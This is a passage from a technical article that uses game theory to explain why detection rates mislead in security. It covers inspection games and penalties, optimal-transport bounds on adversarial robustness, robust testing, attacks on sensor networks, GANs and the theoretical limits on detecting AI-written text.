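The detection rate falls in all four rows below the first, but the defender is better off in two and worse off in two. The last row is the closest to an improvement in the detector, since normal users look less like attackers. The detection rate still halves, because attackers find it harder to blend in and choose the riskier attacks less often.

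At a penalty of 3, if the defender flagged the behaviour worth 8, it would lose 4 per attacker to false alarms and recover at most 3. It therefore flags nobody, and every attacker takes 8. As the penalty grows without limit, detection also approaches 0%, but nearly every attacker settles for 2. A detection rate near zero can therefore occur with either the worst outcome for the defender or the best.

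The share of alarms that are correct is no better a measure of a detector's quality. On any behaviour that the defender flags only some of the time, the ratio of attackers to normal users is c_fa to c_d. In the original example, half of all alarms are correct. When c_d doubles, this falls to a third, even though the defender is better off. Judging a detector from such figures requires knowing the payoffs, and any error in an analyst's assumed payoffs carries over into the figures.

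Dritsoula and colleagues also examine what a defender gains from an extra source of data. In their simulation, the attacker chooses how often to access a valuable server and how aggressively to scan the rest of the network. The defender at first monitors only server access. When it adds the scanning data, its payoff rises until attackers notice and adapt. Most of the gain then disappears, although the defender remains better off than with server data alone. The detection rate a company measures in the weeks after deploying a new feature can therefore be well above the rate after attackers adapt.

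Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, report a similar adaptation in a different problem, where an attacker edits the links in a network to hide members of a group. An attacker that doesn't anticipate a defence makes the most effective edits, which the defender easily spots and counters. After repeated rounds against a defender, the attacker shifts to less noticeable edits. The paper calls the end state a Nash equilibrium, though alternating updates to the attacker and defender don't generally guarantee one.

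### Do higher penalties deter attackers?

Economists and arms-control researchers had studied such contests for decades as inspection games, in which an inspector decides when to check and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argued from the simplest version that raising the penalty for a crime doesn't change how often people commit it.

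His example is speeding. Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding when the police aren't enforcing the limit and loses 4 when they are. Compared with not enforcing the limit, the police gain 3 by enforcing it if the driver speeds and lose 1 if the driver obeys. The driver is indifferent between speeding and obeying when the police enforce the limit 20% of the time, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The police are indifferent between enforcing and not enforcing when 25% of drivers speed, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

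If the fine rises so that a caught driver loses 9, the police need to enforce the limit only 10% of the time to keep drivers indifferent, half as often as before. But the share of drivers who speed stays at 25%, because it depends only on the payoffs of the police, which haven't changed. Tsebelis applies the same argument to rewards for obeying the law. He calls the usual view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a thinking opponent as part of nature.

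In the three-attack example, a higher penalty did make attackers more cautious, because c_d is also the defender's gain from a detection. Suppose instead that the attacker's loss doubles to 20 but the defender's gain stays at 10. The attackers' frequencies stay at 20%, 40% and 40%, as Tsebelis would predict. The detection rate halves to 18%, and the defender's payoff remains −5.6, since the saving on false alarms equals the loss from catching fewer attackers.

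Tsebelis found some support in a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Nagin judged the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter. This support is weak because failing to establish an effect doesn't show that the effect is zero.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992) that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. They argued that even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the options are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. A large change can remove the mixed equilibrium. For example, if the state paid drivers more for obeying than they could gain by speeding, everyone would obey.

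Their point about the order of moves matters more for security. Police who can commit to patrolling just over 20% of the time stop speeding entirely, and a higher fine lets them do so with fewer patrols. Tsebelis had argued that the order made no difference because the police would cut their patrols as soon as drivers began to obey, which commitment rules out. Likewise, in the modified three-attack example, a defender that commits to flagging the behaviours worth 5 and 8 slightly more than 15% and 30% of the time, respectively, makes every attacker choose the attack worth 2. The defender's payoff is then about −3.8 instead of −5.6, and its detection rate is zero.

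In the original game of Dritsoula and colleagues, committing first brings no such gain, because that game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

An inspector who moves first can also make matters worse for the public. Andreozzi (2004) studies this kind of inspector in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*. The speeding example shows how a reward could have the effect in his title. To match the gains and losses above, we can give the police 0 when they don't patrol and everyone obeys, −1 for a wasted patrol, −1 for a speeder who escapes and 2 for one they catch. If they patrol just over 20% of the time, nobody speeds and they get about −0.2. If they patrol just under 20% of the time, everyone speeds and they get about 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so they prefer to deter speeding.

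If the payoff for a catch rises from 2 to 4, letting everyone speed is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 to the police, which is more than the −0.2 they get when nobody speeds. They therefore patrol slightly less, and everybody speeds instead of nobody. If both sides moved at once, the same increase would reduce speeding from 25% to about 17%. Paying a security team per detection could give it a similar reason to allow more attacks.

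Tsebelis answered his critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one with more strategies and one in which neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly. In both models, higher penalties still changed policing but not crime. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for obeying the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players adapt over time instead of calculating an equilibrium.

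*How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2025) reports an experiment that varied how severely an officer was reprimanded for punishing innocent people. Stronger reprimands left crime unchanged and raised civilians' incomes. In the simplest inspection game, a harsher penalty for needless enforcement should increase crime, because the inspectee's behaviour depends on the inspector's payoffs. The experiment isn't a clean test of that prediction because its officers chose between patrolling and investigating, a distinction the simple game doesn't make.

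Everyone in this dispute accepts that in a mixed equilibrium each side's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. They disagree about when the simple game describes real policing. To interpret a detection rate, a reader therefore also needs to know who gains from a detection and whether the defender committed to its policy in advance.

### Choosing an operating point

When a detector flags every score above a threshold, a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless users. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold, and the operating point is the point on the curve that the defender picks.

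Suppose one threshold detects 90% of attacks with a 10% false alarm rate, and a stricter one detects 60% with a 1% false alarm rate. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, then among a thousand users the first threshold catches 0.9 attackers on average and flags about 100 harmless people, while the second catches 0.6 and flags about 10. The first threshold is better only if catching one more attacker justifies about 300 more false alarms. This calculation assumes that attackers don't respond to the choice of threshold.

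*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which an opponent influences the data. As Dritsoula and colleagues describe it, the approach begins with a zero-sum game at a fixed false alarm rate, in which the inspector looks for the test most likely to detect a violation and the inspectee looks for the violation that is hardest to detect. The resulting detection rate depends on the data and the available tests, and statistical constraints limit how high it can be. A second, non-zero-sum game then determines the false alarm rate and whether the inspectee commits a violation at all.

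This separation helps show how much of a detection rate is due to the detector. The zero-sum game gives the best detection rate that the inspector can guarantee at a given false alarm rate, such as 1%, and doubling a fine doesn't change it. But doubling the fine can change which false alarm rate the inspector chooses in the second game, and the reported detection rate will then change too.

Lisý and colleagues model the choice of operating point as a non-zero-sum game. As Dritsoula and colleagues describe it, both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and the defender catches the attacker if the attacker's number is higher. The equilibrium is again mixed, and Lisý and colleagues approximate it by dividing the range into small steps. The model takes the ROC curve as given, so it applies to any detector that outputs a score, but it doesn't cover how the defender should combine features to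 produce that score.

The defender in the three-attack example also mixes operating points, running at a false alarm rate of 0% with probability 0.4, 10% with probability 0.3 and 20% with probability 0.3. The average false alarm rate is 9%, which is not the rate of any one threshold.

The defender doesn't always have to randomise in games where the players' goals are opposed but unequal. Brückner, Scheffer and colleagues restrict the defender to choosing the weights of a particular form of classifier, such as logistic regression, and identify conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. A developer can deploy the defender's equilibrium strategy as an ordinary fixed model, but the equilibrium holds only among classifiers of the chosen form. Dritsoula and colleagues start from all possible classifiers and find that the defender has to randomise in most cases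 of interest.

### Attempts and campaigns

All the rates so far are per attempt, but attackers often try more than once. At the equilibrium of the detector table, the company catches 66% of attacks. If an attacker can make five independent attempts and loses nothing when the company catches one, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.66^5 \approx 87\%$$

Now suppose that one detection ends the campaign, for example because the company bans the attacker, and that the attacker needs three successes in a row. The chance is

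$$0.34^3 \approx 4\%$$

The same detection rate describes a nearly useless defence in one case and a strong one in the other.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. In the extreme case, 34% of malicious files always get past the company's detectors and the other 66% never do. An attacker who sends the same file five times then has a 34% chance of at least one success instead of 87%. But the chance of three successes in a row rises from 4% to 34%, because if the first attempt works, the next two will too. An attacker who learns from failures and changes the file will do better than one who keeps sending the same file.

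The rate per attempt also depends on how easily an attacker can start again, because this affects the penalty c_d. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret the penalty as the future income an attacker loses when exposed. With a payoff of 2 per attack, a penalty of 10 corresponds to losing five further attacks. If a banned attacker can open a new account within minutes, the penalty may be closer to zero, and the defender in the example would then flag nobody.

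When inspection continues over time, we can instead measure how long it takes to raise an alarm. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) considers an endless series of inspections in which both players value later payoffs less. The inspector can then choose a procedure using only the average time to an alarm when the inspectee obeys the rules and the average time when they don't. In the three-attack example, if each user's behavior is independent from one period to the next, the defender flags an attacker after 2.8 periods on average and a normal user after 11.

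Dresher's inspection game models a whole campaign directly. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) presents the game and extends it to several violations. In Dresher's version, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The inspectee sees when the inspector uses one and plans at most one violation. A detected violation ends the game.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 to the inspectee and a detected one costs them 1, with the opposite payoffs for the inspector. At equilibrium, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability one third, and the inspectee violates in the first period with the same probability. There are four possible outcomes:

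- The inspector catches a violation in the first period, with probability 1/9.
- The inspectee violates in the first period while the inspector is absent, with probability 2/9.
- The inspector uses the inspection on a law-abiding first period, and the inspectee then violates freely in the second, with probability 2/9.
- Neither acts in the first period. The inspectee knows that an inspection is coming in the second and obeys, with probability 4/9.

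The inspectee violates in five cases out of nine and the inspector catches one of the five, a detection rate of 20%, although the inspection covers half of the periods. The detection rate leaves out the other four cases, in which the inspectee never violates, even though these are also good outcomes for the inspector.

Von Stengel also analyses a version in which even a detected violation is bad for both sides, as it might be when an inspector finds that a country has diverted nuclear material. The inspector can then gain by announcing the same random schedule in advance. The inspectee obeys as long as an inspection remains. In the two-period case, the only violations left follow an inspection in the first period, when the inspectee knows that no inspections remain. The inspector catches none of them, so the detection rate falls to zero even though the inspector is better off.

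## When the value can be calculated from the data

Inspection games require assumed values for rewards, penalties and false alarms. A simpler game counts only errors and lets the defender use any classifier. Its value depends on how the inputs of each class are distributed and how far the attacker can move them. A formula gives the value for some distributions, and a computer can sometimes calculate it for a finite set of images.

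### The least error without an attacker

Suppose a company knows only whether a file is small, medium or large. Half of all files are malicious. Of the harmless files, 50% are small, 30% are medium and 20% are large. Of the malicious files, 20% are small, 30% are medium and 50% are large.

The best rule flags large files and passes small ones. Medium files are equally common in both classes, so flagging or passing them gives the same error rate. If the rule passes them, it misclassifies 20% of the harmless files and 50% of the malicious ones, an error rate of 35%.

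In general, write P₀(A) and P₁(A) for the shares of harmless and malicious inputs that fall in a set A. A rule that flags the inputs in A has an error rate of ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], so the best choice of A makes P₁(A) − P₀(A) as large as possible. Statisticians call this largest difference the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when the two classes have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. With equally common classes, the least possible error is

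$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

Here the largest difference is 50% − 20% for large files, so TV is 0.3 and the least error is 35%.

We can also find the total variation distance by pairing files. If we match 100 harmless files with 100 malicious ones so that as few pairs as possible differ in size, we get 20 small pairs, 30 medium pairs and 20 large pairs. The other 30 pairs differ in size, so the distance is again 30%.

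### Adding an attacker

Now suppose the classes are pictures of cats and dogs, and an attacker can move any picture by at most ε. If a cat picture and a dog picture are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them. The classifier must give that picture one label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Such a pair is therefore as bad for the defender as two identical pictures with different labels.

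The total variation distance counted pairs that differ at all. With an attacker, only pairs more than 2ε apart count:

$$D_\varepsilon = \inf_{\text{pairings}}\; \Pr\big[\text{distance between paired points} > 2\varepsilon\big], \qquad \text{least error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - D_\varepsilon)$$

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved a result of this form in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Optimal transport is the study of how to match one distribution with another at the smallest total penalty. Here, a pair of points has a penalty of 1 if they are too far apart to merge and 0 otherwise. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

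To show that this is the value of the game, we need a guarantee for each side. The attacker can take the best pairing and move both animals in every close pair to their midpoint without knowing the classifier. Close pairs make up a share 1 − D_ε of the total, and any classifier misclassifies at least half of the animals in them.

The defender's guarantee comes from Strassen's theorem, which gives another formula for the same quantity:

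$$D_\varepsilon = \sup_{A}\,\big\{P_1(A) - P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\}$$

Here P₀ and P₁ describe cats and dogs, and A^{2ε} contains every picture within 2ε of the set A. The defender finds the best A and labels everything within ε of it a dog. A dog that starts in A can't leave that region, and a cat that starts more than 2ε from A can't enter it. The error rate is therefore at most ½[1 − P₁(A) + P₀(A^{2ε})], which is the attacker's figure. (If no set attains the supremum exactly, the defender can still come as close as it likes.)

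This defender uses a single fixed classifier, which agrees with Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' finding that randomising can't beat the best deterministic classifier when there are two classes.

### Two normal distributions

Suppose each input is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 in the positive class or −1 in the negative class. Without an attacker, the best rule calls an input positive if it is above zero. This rule is wrong 15.9% of the time.

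An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower every input from the positive class by 0.5 and raise every input from the negative class by 0.5. The classes then have normal distributions with means +0.5 and −0.5, and no rule can separate them with an error below 30.9%. The rule that splits at zero has an error of at most 30.9% against any attack within the budget, so the value is 30.9%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can make the two distributions coincide, and every classifier is then wrong half the time.

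Bhagoji and colleagues prove the version with many features, where linear classifiers are still optimal. Suppose we add a second, independent feature with means +0.3 and −0.3 in the two classes, and let the attacker shift each feature by up to 0.5. Without an attacker, the extra feature lowers the minimum error from 15.9% to 14.8%. The attacker can cancel this benefit by shifting the feature by 0.3 so that it looks the same in both classes, which leaves the minimum error at 30.9%. The attacker in the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found does the same thing, and also uses less than its full budget.

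The best classifier has changed too. Without an attacker, it gives some weight to the second feature. If the company keeps that classifier when attackers arrive, the attackers can exploit this weight, and the error rate is 33.7% instead of 30.9%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) warns against confusing the least possible error under attack with the error of the ordinary optimal classifier under attack.

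Average distances offer a shortcut for bounding the error, but Pydi and Jog note that such bounds are often too loose to use. They show that the error is at least ½(1 − W/2ε), where W is the smallest average distance that any pairing can achieve. In the one-feature example, W is 2, so at a budget of 1 this lower bound is zero, while the true error is 50%.

### Five cats and five dogs

With a finite set of pictures, finding the value is a matching problem. Draw a link between a cat and a dog whenever they are within 2ε of each other. Suppose there are six links:

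- Cat 1 is linked to dogs 1, 2 and 3.
- Dog 4 is linked to cats 2 and 3.
- Cat 4 is linked to dog 5.

Cat 5 has no links. We can choose at most three links that share no animal, for example cat 1 with dog 1, cat 2 with dog 4, and cat 4 with dog 5. The attacker merges each of these pairs and forces three errors among ten animals, so the lowest possible error is at least 30%.

The defender can also hold it to 30%. If it gives up on cat 1, dog 4 and cat 4, no links remain among the other seven animals, so a single classifier can protect all of them. With two classes, the largest number of separate links always equals the smallest number of animals the defender has to give up, by a theorem of König and Egerváry.

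The number of links alone is a poor guide to the number of forced errors. This example has six links but only three forced errors, because one unusual cat is in three of the links.

### Bounds for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to pairs of classes from standard image datasets, with 2,000 training images from each class. They computed the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, kept the pairs within 2ε, and ran a standard matching algorithm.

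When ε limits the change to each pixel, the bound on error is nearly always zero. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the bound for threes against sevens is zero except at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey and the lowest possible error is 50%. For two classes of CIFAR-10, the bound becomes non-zero only above ε = 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. These training images therefore don't rule out a perfect score at the values of ε that researchers normally test.

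Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method to more than two classes. Links between pairs are no longer enough, because an attacker may be able to turn a cat, a dog and a fox into the same picture. Their method lists every group of images from different classes that the attacker can merge. For each image v it then chooses q_v, the probability that the classifier labels v correctly under attack, to solve

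$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_v p_v\, q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every mergeable group } e$$

where p_v is the share of the data that v represents. The constraint says that the probabilities of all labels for the merged picture can't add up to more than 1. This is a linear program, and its value is the highest possible robust accuracy. The attacker's best strategy is the solution of the dual program, as it was for the detector table.

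In the earlier example of one cat, one dog and one fox, the constraints allow a probability of ½ for each animal, which matches the robust accuracy from tossing a coin. If the attacker could merge all three animals instead of only two, the probabilities would have to add up to 1 and robust accuracy would fall to one third. With three or more classes, finding the best classifier that doesn't randomise is NP-hard in general.

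Dai and colleagues could not solve the full program for ten classes because the number of groups grows too quickly. Instead, they calculated lower and upper bounds on the value. Ignoring groups larger than a chosen size (two, three or four) removes constraints on the classifier, which gives a lower bound on the least error.

A random procedure gives an upper bound on the least error. It puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before every image it conflicts with. An image with three conflicts is kept a quarter of the time. No two of the kept images conflict, so a classifier can protect them all. The procedure keeps 5.1 of the ten cats and dogs on average, so the least error is at most 49%. The true figure is 30%. Dai and colleagues tighten the bound by favouring images that the linear program protects.

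The budget here is the distance between images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white. The lowest possible error on the training images was zero at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0 for MNIST, and at 1.0 and 2.0 for CIFAR-10. The best models with proven robustness had error rates between 27% and 80% at these budgets. The upper bound on the lowest possible error rises sharply from a budget of 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Part of that rise comes from the bound becoming looser, so it doesn't show where the lowest possible error itself rises.

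Larger groups made little difference. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four, but adding them did not change the lower bound. In their three-class problems, groups of three mattered only once the minimum error exceeded 40%.

### Why a sample can mislead

All of these image figures are exact for the images in the calculation but may be badly wrong for new ones. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers from each of the two normal distributions above, with no attacker. No two numbers will be identical, so some rule labels all 2,000 correctly and the lowest possible error on the sample is zero, even though the lowest possible error on new draws is 15.9%.

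On average, the least error calculated from a random sample understates the true least error. For any classifier chosen in advance, the error on the sample equals the true error on average. But the calculation picks the best classifier after seeing the sample, which can only lower the result.

With an attacker and a single feature, the value calculated from a few thousand draws would be close to the true one, because many points from opposite classes fall within 2ε of each other. Now suppose each input has 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 image does. The first number follows the two normal distributions above, and the rest are standard normal noise with no information about the class. An attacker who can move an input a total distance of 0.5 shifts the first number, so the lowest possible error is again 30.9%.

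In a sample, though, two inputs are typically about 78 apart because of the noise. Almost no realistic sample would contain a pair within a distance of 1, so the matching algorithm returns a least error of zero. Real images are far more regular than this noise, so the gap is presumably smaller for them, but nobody knows by how much.

A positive value on training images is more informative than a value of zero, because it means no classifier can achieve perfect robust accuracy on those images. A value of zero means only that some classifier could, perhaps by memorising each image and its surroundings. Some of the gap between trained models and these bounds may arise because generalising is difficult, but Dai and colleagues also found a large gap on the training images, which generalisation can't explain.

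### Tests against the worst distribution

Statisticians studied games of this kind long before anyone attacked image classifiers. A detector that decides whether an input is harmless or malicious performs a hypothesis test, and an attacker who can alter the inputs chooses which distributions the test must separate. In the one-feature example, the attacker's best choice was the pair of normal distributions with means +0.5 and −0.5. Statisticians call such a pair least favourable. A test is minimax if it is optimal against this pair and does no worse against any other pair the attacker could choose.

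In 1965, Huber found least favourable pairs for a different attacker, which can replace a share η of the observations with any values but can't shift the rest. For a single observation from the normal distributions above and η = 0.1, the test that splits at zero is still the best. It is wrong about every replaced observation and 15.9% of the rest, so its error is 10% + 0.9 × 15.9% = 24.3%.

With several observations, the best test does change. The usual test compares how likely the whole set is under each hypothesis, which for these distributions means adding up the observations and checking the sign of the sum. One observation of +10 can outweigh nine ordinary ones near −1. Huber's test limits how much a replaced observation can affect the result. At η = 0.1, it treats anything above about 0.69 as 0.69 and anything below about −0.69 as −0.69.

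*The Source Identification Game* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) adds an attacker to a forensics problem. An analyst has to decide whether a sequence of symbols came from a known source, such as a particular camera. The attacker alters a sequence from another source to pass the test, within a limit on the average change per symbol. The analyst looks only at how often each symbol appears, and must keep the chance of rejecting a genuine sequence below a limit that falls exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

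Under these rules, the analyst's best test for long sequences doesn't depend on what the attacker does. The analyst measures how far the observed frequencies diverge from the known source's and rejects the sequence if the divergence is too large. The attacker's best response is to bring the frequencies as close to the known source's as the budget allows.

For example, suppose the genuine source produces ones 50% of the time and the attacker's source produces them 30% of the time. An attacker who can change 20% of the symbols turns zeros into ones until the frequencies match, and no test based on frequencies will catch the forgery. An attacker limited to 10% reaches only 40% ones. In a sequence of 100 symbols, 40% is two standard deviations below the expected 50%, so the forgery often passes a strict test. In a sequence of 10,000 symbols, it is 20 standard deviations below.

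The critical budget of 20% is an optimal transport cost, the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. Barni and Tondi later called this quantity the security margin. The margin uses the average change because their attacker may use its whole budget on a few symbols.

Pydi and Jog prove that an attacker with a limit on the average change is always at least as strong as one with the same limit on the change to each input. Suppose cats are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every dog is at 0, and the limit is 0.25. If the limit applies to each input, the attacker can merge dogs only with cats below 0.5, so the lowest possible error is 25%. If it applies to the average, the attacker can halve every cat's position and spread the dogs evenly from 0 to 0.5. Each class then moves by 0.25 on average, and the two classes become identical, so the lowest possible error is 50%.

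### Sensors that an attacker can corrupt

When no formula exists, researchers can estimate the payoffs by simulation and solve the resulting table. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, does this for a network that has to decide which of two states a system is in. (The work is a doctoral thesis that appears to date from about 2016.)

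Twenty sensors each take a reading, which is normally distributed around −1 in one state and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The sensors exchange messages until they agree on the average, then use its sign to decide which state they are in. Without an attacker, the network is wrong about four times in a million.

The attacker knows the true state and, with a fixed probability, replaces each reading with a number of magnitude Δ and the wrong sign. If the true mean is −1 and two of the twenty readings are replaced, any Δ above 9 makes the expected average positive. To prevent this, each sensor discards its reading if the magnitude exceeds a threshold η.

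The attacker wants Δ to be large but not above η, and the defender wants η to be just below Δ, so neither has a safe fixed choice. The defender can't simply set η very low, because the sensors would then discard most honest readings. If they discard all of them, the network has to guess.

Kallas let both players choose values in steps of 0.2 and ran 100,000 simulated trials for each setting. At the mixed equilibrium, the network's error probability was 0.0176 when the attacker corrupted each reading with probability 0.1, and 0.1097 when it did so with probability 0.2. The standard errors from simulation are about 0.0004 and 0.001, so it is reasonable to round these results to 1.8% and 11%.

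These are the values of a restricted game in which the defender can only discard large readings. The defender does better if each sensor reports only the sign of its reading and the network follows the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. An honest reading has the wrong sign 15.9% of the time, and in the worst case every corrupted reading has the wrong sign. If each reading is corrupted with probability 0.1, each sensor is then wrong 24.3% of the time, but the network of twenty sensors is wrong 0.7% of the time. With a probability of 0.2, the network is wrong 5.7% of the time.

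Both figures hold whatever Δ the attacker chooses, and they are about half the equilibrium error probabilities or less. They are lower because, as in Huber's test, limiting what a suspicious reading can contribute is safer than accepting it in full and wastes less information than discarding it. So the 1.8% and 11% measure how well a network can do with discarding thresholds, but the corrupted data allow a lower error.

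### An ideal generator and an ideal discriminator

Some attackers have no genuine input to alter, so they forge one from scratch. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, a training method based on this kind of contest between a forger and a detector. One network, the generator, produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. A second, the discriminator, receives both real and generated examples and classifies each as real or generated.

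If half of the examples are real, the best discriminator is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. Suppose real data contain ones 50% of the time and the generator produces them 30% of the time. Then TV is 0.2, and the best discriminator is right 60% of the time on a single symbol.

No perturbation budget limits the generator. If it can represent the real distribution at all, its best strategy is to copy that distribution exactly. TV is then zero, and every discriminator is right half the time. In the notation of Goodfellow and colleagues, the best discriminator gives an example x a probability of being real equal to

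$$D^{*}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

which is ½ everywhere once the two distributions match. The generator has no reason to change, and the discriminator has no better reply.

A discriminator's 50% accuracy is a sign of equilibrium only if no other discriminator could do better against the same generator. A badly trained discriminator can also score 50%, even against a poor generator. To check, a developer can freeze the generator and train a stronger discriminator against it. If that discriminator does better than chance on new examples, the pair was not at equilibrium. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because an even stronger discriminator might.

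An accuracy of 50% doesn't determine the detection rate. A discriminator that flags 90% of generated examples and 90% of real ones is right half the time, and so is one that flags nothing.

### Limits on detecting AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text acts as the discriminator. Researchers usually measure detectors by the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5.

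Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on this figure in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). For every detector,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

where TV is the distance between the distributions of AI and human text. The proof takes two steps. By the definition of TV, a detector's detection rate can't exceed its false alarm rate by more than TV, and it can't exceed 1. The highest possible ROC curve therefore starts at TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side.

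Suppose AI and human writers differ in a single habit, which appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.1, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of AI sentences. As language models imitate people more closely, TV falls and the upper limit on AUROC approaches 0.5.

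Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that TV grows with the amount of text. A detector given 100 independent sentences can count how many show the habit. The count averages 55 for the AI and 45 for people, and TV rises from 0.1 to about 0.68. This raises the limit on the AUROC to 0.95, and the best detector achieves about 0.92. Unless AI and human text have exactly the same distribution, a detector can separate them almost perfectly with enough independent text.

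The two results are compatible, since the first gives the limit at a given TV and the second describes how TV changes with length. Halving the difference in how often the habit appears in AI and human text quadruples the length needed to reach the same TV. If the habit appeared in 52.5% of AI sentences and 47.5% of human ones, the detector would need 400 sentences instead of 100. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a short essay or a product review.

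A detector can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at a strict operating point. In the example with 100 sentences, the detector has an AUROC of 0.92 but catches only about 38% of the AI texts at a false alarm rate near 1%.

The sentences in a real document aren't independent either. They share an author, a topic and often an editor, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 independent ones. Writers can also respond to the detector by asking a model to paraphrase its output or by editing the text by hand, which may remove the habit that the detector counts.

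Nobody can calculate TV for real text, because nobody knows the full distribution of what people write, but a working detector gives a lower bound. Rearranging the inequality gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUROC), so a true AUROC of 0.95 means that TV is at least 0.68 for texts of the kind and length the detector was tested on. A detector that fails puts no upper limit on TV, because a better one may still exist.

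## What attacks and certificates measure

For most real systems nobody can calculate the value of the game, so developers attack their own defences or try to prove that no attack works. What these results imply about the value V follows from one inequality. Take any mixture p of the company's detectors and any mixture q of attacks, and write r(p, q) for the detection rate. Then

$$\min_{A}\, r(p,A)\;\le\; V\;\le\;\max_{D}\, r(D,q)$$

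The left side is the defence's guarantee, which is at most V. The right side is the rate the best detector achieves against q, which is at least V whatever q the attacker chooses.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget changes a given prediction. If a developer can certify correct predictions on 40% of inputs, the defence guarantees at least 40% accuracy under any such attack, so V is at least 40%.

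An attack test gives less information. If the company tests D1 only against A1 and measures 90% detection, it learns that D1 guarantees at most 90%. D1's true guarantee is 10%, because A2 lowers detection to that rate. The value of that game is 66%, which lies between the two rates. Testing a single defence therefore doesn't bound the value from above or below, whether the attack fails or succeeds.

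Bounding the value from above requires an attack strategy that works against every defence. An attacker who uses A1 70% of the time holds both detectors to 66%. In the exact transport bounds, the attacker limits every classifier in the same way by merging pairs of cats and dogs. Pal and Vidal call such strategies "provable attacks" and observe that researchers have largely ignored them while working on provable defences.

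| Evidence | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| **A proof about one defence that covers every allowed attack** | The defence's guarantee and the value, from below |
| **The result of one attack on one defence** | The defence's guarantee, from above |
| **A proof about one attack strategy that covers every defence** | The value, from above |

### A third attack

Suppose attackers invent A3, which D1 catches 50% of the time and D2 catches 40% of the time.

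| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Attack A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector D1** | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| **Detector D2** | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The company's old mixture, which runs D1 on one file in five, catches only 42% of A3 attacks (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 40%). The 66% was the value of a restricted game that left out A3.

The company can recover a little by solving the larger game. If it runs D1 with probability p, it catches (80 − 70p)% of A2 attacks and (40 + 10p)% of A3 attacks. Both rates are 45% at p = 0.5. This mix would catch 75% of A1 attacks, so attackers drop A1. They use A2 one time in eight and A3 otherwise, which limits either detector to catching 45% of attacks.

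Leaving out attacks can only raise the calculated value or leave it unchanged, because the attacker has fewer options. Leaving out defences can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If both lists are incomplete, the error can go either way:

| Detectors in the game | Attacks in the game | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| **D1 and D2** | A1, A2 and A3 | 45% |
| **D1 and D2** | A1 and A2 | 66% |
| **D2** | A1, A2 and A3 | 40% |
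| **D1** | A1 | 90% |
| **D1** | A1 and A2 | 10% |

In practice both lists are nearly always incomplete, since researchers keep inventing new attacks and new defences.

### A game built from experiments

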